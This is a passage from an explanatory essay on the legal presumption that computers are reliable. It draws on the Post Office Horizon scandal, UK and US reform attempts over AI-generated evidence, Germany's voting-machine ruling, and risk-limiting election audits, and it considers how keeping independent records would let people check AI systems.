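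Civil courts were no easier for postmasters. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton for about £26,000 in 2006, he couldn't afford a lawyer and represented himself. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000. That would have discouraged most postmasters who heard about it from defending themselves in court.

The presumption also treated software like a mechanical instrument. A fault in a weighing scale is often obvious, but a faulty accounting program can produce a plausible total. Bentham's Gaze adds that whether a computer was "working" is rarely a yes-or-no question, since all large programs contain bugs and some bugs appear only in unusual circumstances.

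Even excellent overall reliability would have been weak evidence against a particular postmaster. Suppose 12,000 branches closed their accounts once a month, and Horizon created a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. It would be right 99.99% of the time but would still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. The Post Office prosecuted roughly 700 people between 1999 and 2015, or about 45 a year. If every false shortfall led to a prosecution, almost a third of the defendants would be innocent. The error rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a court needs to know how often the software is wrong *among the accounts that lead to prosecutions*, which are a small and unusual selection, like the alarms from the X-ray program.

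#### The 2019 judgment

The records came out only when 555 people, led by the former postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the Known Error Log and called it a red herring. Once experts on both sides could study the log and related records, they found many bugs. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. He described the version in use until 2010 as not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's transactions without the postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

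The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more. About £46 million of the claimants' earlier £57.75 million settlement with the Post Office went on legal and funding costs, and no single defendant could have paid for an investigation on that scale.

#### How much the presumption was to blame

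According to Bentham's Gaze, the Post Office relied on the presumption that computers are reliable in its prosecutions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the journalist's site Post Office Scandal, is more cautious, because its author knows of no postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Both may be right, since nobody needs to mention the rule if nobody in court expects the prosecution to prove that a computer worked.

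Other failures also mattered. The Post Office, as prosecutor, did not meet its existing duty to disclose material that might help the defence. Many postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge, so no jury considered Horizon's reliability in their cases. Castleton bore the burden of proof mainly because he had signed the accounts, which the judge treated as binding unless he could prove them wrong.

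Section 69 might not have protected the postmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, although she was no computer expert. A Post Office manager who sincerely believed in Horizon could have given similar evidence. Section 69 was still in force in the 1990s when the Post Office prosecuted people over shortfalls that appeared in Capture, an earlier accounting program. The government has since agreed to compensate Capture's victims. In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction, which was on its way to the Court of Appeal.

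The proposal published on Bentham's Gaze therefore concentrates on access to records. If a party had reasonable grounds to challenge important computer evidence, the other side would first have to disclose its records of known bugs, its audits, and evidence that it handled error reports and software changes properly. If these revealed problems or were inadequate, a more detailed investigation would follow. According to the proposal, this would cost little, because any well-run system already has such records.

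A list of known bugs would be less useful for a learned model, since many of its errors don't come from a fault anybody can locate and describe. A defendant would need substitutes, such as test results for people or recordings like those in her case, complaints from other users, and the exact version of the model that produced the evidence.

### Attempts to change the English rule

In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The Ministry of Justice summarised the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI, and excluding what a device only records. The reform would cover Horizon's accounts but not text messages or photographs. The proposal also excluded breathalyser readouts, even though a breathalyser calculates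 its result, so convenience seems to have partly influenced where the ministry drew the line.

Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. In the debate on 11 February 2026, published by Parallel Parliament as *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, agreed that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she warned that such a broad change could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because they deal with text messages, medical records and police printouts every day. She thought there was a stronger case for changing the rule where a conviction depends solely or mainly on computer evidence.

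Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and proposed a narrower one on 10 March. The new amendment, as published on Parallel Parliament, would have abolished the presumption but still allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. These exceptions answer much of the standstill objection, since prosecutors wouldn't need to prove the accuracy of an undisputed text message. If some defendants challenged everything to cause delay, judges could reject the challenges that had no reasonable basis.

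Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the postmasters, pointed to stricter rules abroad. He cited a letter in which Levitt said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. He understood that Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than through a new law. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and, according to Parallel Parliament, asked how someone could challenge a computer's error without proper access to the system that made it.

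Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, and said that much would depend on the details of the new rules and the guidance for prosecutors. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (UK Parliament, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, 2026) without either amendment, so the presumption stayed in place. New court rules could still help defendants by requiring prosecutors to disclose records of faults early, but as Arbuthnot complained, courts would go on assuming that the computer was right.

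### The American proposal

American federal courts already apply a reliability test to expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that her testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that she has applied reliably. If she used an AI tool, the court can examine the tool as well. But if a police officer runs a face-recognition program without knowing how it works and tells the jury whom it matched, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply, because he isn't testifying as an expert.

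A committee chaired by Judge Jesse Furman has tried to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the committee's proposed Rule 707, which was published for comment in August 2025. The rule would cover "machine-generated" evidence that is offered without an expert but is the kind of conclusion an expert would normally give. Such evidence would have to pass the same test as an expert's opinion, and the side offering it would have to show that it was reliable.

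The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Many commenters objected to the rule's scope. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, complained that the term "machine-generated" covered far more than machine learning. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

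The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that explains how to present a machine's conclusion without an expert could lead more lawyers to do so, even though nobody can cross-examine a program.

The committee revised the draft in response. The new version covers only AI and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert must normally explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the system had been tested in circumstances like those of the case, whether outsiders had evaluated it, and whether the opponent could access it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence unless an expert can describe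 the system's training and show that its error rate is low.

This would help a defendant matched by face recognition, but it probably wouldn't have helped the postmasters. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, but Horizon mostly added up transactions. American courts usually admit such accounts as business records unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. An American shopkeeper accused because of faulty accounting software would therefore start with much the same disadvantage as an English postmaster.

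On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised rule out for public comment. Its report for the senior rules committee's June meeting listed Rule 707 for information only, with no request for approval. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. Furman's committee planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting, on 15 October according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). By autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

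*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) summarises a different solution, proposed by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. The rule against hearsay generally stops a witness from repeating in court what another person told her. Bellin would extend that rule to statements by AI, so a police officer couldn't simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The rule's many exceptions would still let some AI evidence in. Furman's committee doubted that hearsay was the right model, because the usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI. A practical advantage of Bellin's idea is that judges already know the hearsay rules well.

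#### Suspected fakes

Courts face a related problem with deepfakes, realistic recordings or images fabricated by AI. Furman's committee has drafted a rule that splits the burden of proof between the parties. A party who alleges a fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. The rule resembles the English presumption and shares its weakness, because a defendant may be unable to get the original file or pay someone to examine it.

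The committee isn't yet convinced that it needs this rule either. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake allegation, though the survey couldn't count fakes that nobody had noticed. Ontario is moving sooner, with draft rules that cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

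### The German voting machines

About two million Germans voted on electronic machines made by the Dutch company Nedap in the 2005 federal election. The machines stored votes only in their own memory, so voters could not check that the machines had recorded their choices correctly, and officials could recount only the machines' own data. Two voters, Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, took the matter to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

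In March 2009 the court ruled that using these machines had been unconstitutional. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge, because elections are public. Government experts had tested a sample machine and approved the design, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for a check citizens could make themselves.

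The Wiesners won without showing that any machine had miscounted a vote. Because no miscount had been shown, the court let the election result stand. The postmasters had been asked for evidence of a fault in a system they couldn't examine, whereas the German court required the state to provide a system that people could check.

The court suggested that voting machines could still be acceptable if they also left a record that voters could check, such as a paper ballot. But Germany went back to paper and pencil. Anyone can watch the count at a polling station, and a person who distrusts the officials can keep their own tally.

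### Auditing an election by drawing ballots

American ballots often include dozens of contests, which makes counting every ballot by hand slow. Many states therefore count paper ballots by machine, and some then carry out a risk-limiting audit. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get it, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count replaces the machine's result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand.

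Suppose a machine reports that Smith beat Jones by 60% to 40%, and the risk limit is 5%. BRAVO, a common audit method, keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each ballot for Smith multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for Jones multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Each multiplier is the probability of such a ballot if the report is right, divided by its probability if the contest was a tie. The audit stops when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

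If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Smith and 60 for Jones, the score is

1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

and the audit can stop. When the reported percentages are right, it takes about 150 ballots on average, although an unlucky draw can take several times as many.

The limit of 20 works because the score would be unlikely to reach it if the machine were wrong. If Smith and Jones had actually tied, each ballot would be equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8, so on average the score would stay the same. The score would then behave like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. Her chance of ever reaching £20 can't be more than 1 in 20, since otherwise she would make a profit on average. If Jones had actually won, the score would tend to fall and would be even less likely to reach 20.

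This calculation doesn't depend on the machine working correctly, so the chance of confirming the wrong winner is at most 5% even if the machine has a bug or a criminal has tampered with it. The number of ballots needed depends much more on the margin than on the number of voters, and is about the same in a town as in a large state. A reported result of 52% to 48% requires checking about 3,800 ballots on average, and 51% to 49% requires about 15,000. In a small contest with a margin that close, a full count may be simpler.

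#### What the audit depends on

The paper ballots have to be a good record of what voters wanted. Officials must keep them safe, account for all of them, and draw the sample in a way that nobody can predict or control. Colorado, which began statewide audits of this kind in 2017, has people roll ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection.

A ballot that a machine prints is weaker evidence of a voter's choices than one the voter marks by hand. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Matthew Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock election in which machines changed one vote on each printed ballot. Without prompting, only about 7% of voters reported the error to a poll worker. An audit of those ballots would have confirmed the altered votes.

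Whether such an audit would satisfy the German court is debatable. Anybody can watch the dice, read the ballots and count 90 for Smith and 60 for Jones. Understanding why 150 ballots are enough takes some mathematics, though much less than understanding the software. A voter who doesn't accept the mathematics can at least see that the ballots still exist and that somebody could count them all.

### AI systems that leave an independent record

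Many AI systems could be checked in a similar way, by keeping the material they worked from and having people review a random sample. As with a checkable answer, the reviewers wouldn't need to trust the system, but how much they could establish would depend on what material had been kept.

| Use of AI | Independent record | What people can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data from handwritten forms | The forms | Whether each entry is right |
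| Transcribing a court hearing | The audio, if the court keeps it | Whether the transcript is right |
| Deciding benefit claims | The claimant's documents and the published rules | Whether the decision follows the rules, except where they call for judgment |
| Reading chest X-rays | The image, and later scans for some patients | Much of the result, though radiologists may disagree about the image |
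| Choosing job applicants | The applications | How the rejected applicants compare on paper, but not how well they would have done the job |
| Predicting who will commit another crime | The later records of people who were released | Very little about those who stayed in prison |

Organisations sometimes destroy records that would make an AI system's output easy to check. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that a tool from the company Nabla, which turns conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes, deleted the original audio. Nabla gave data safety as its reason, and patients may well prefer not to have their conversations stored. But if a note leaves out a symptom, the patient has only her memory as evidence of the omission. Keeping the audio for a few weeks, rather than permanently, would still give patients and doctors time to find mistakes.

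In some uses, such as calculating a likelihood ratio from DNA, no record could show whether the program's result is correct, because there is no true figure to compare it with. A court then has to rely instead on evidence about the program itself.

Unlike most uses of AI, an election has one winner, so checking a sample of ballots can settle the result for everybody. A benefits agency decides each person's claim separately. If it rechecks a random sample of decisions and finds no mistakes, its error rate is probably low, but it may still have decided a particular person's claim wrongly. Claimants therefore need the right to have a person re-examine their own files without first showing that the software was faulty.

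AI agents that keep accounts or process orders could put people in the same position as the postmasters if the agents also write the only record of what they did. Bank statements, suppliers' invoices and customers' receipts are better evidence in a dispute because other people produced them. The postmasters had some papers of this kind, but the full record of their transactions was inside Horizon.
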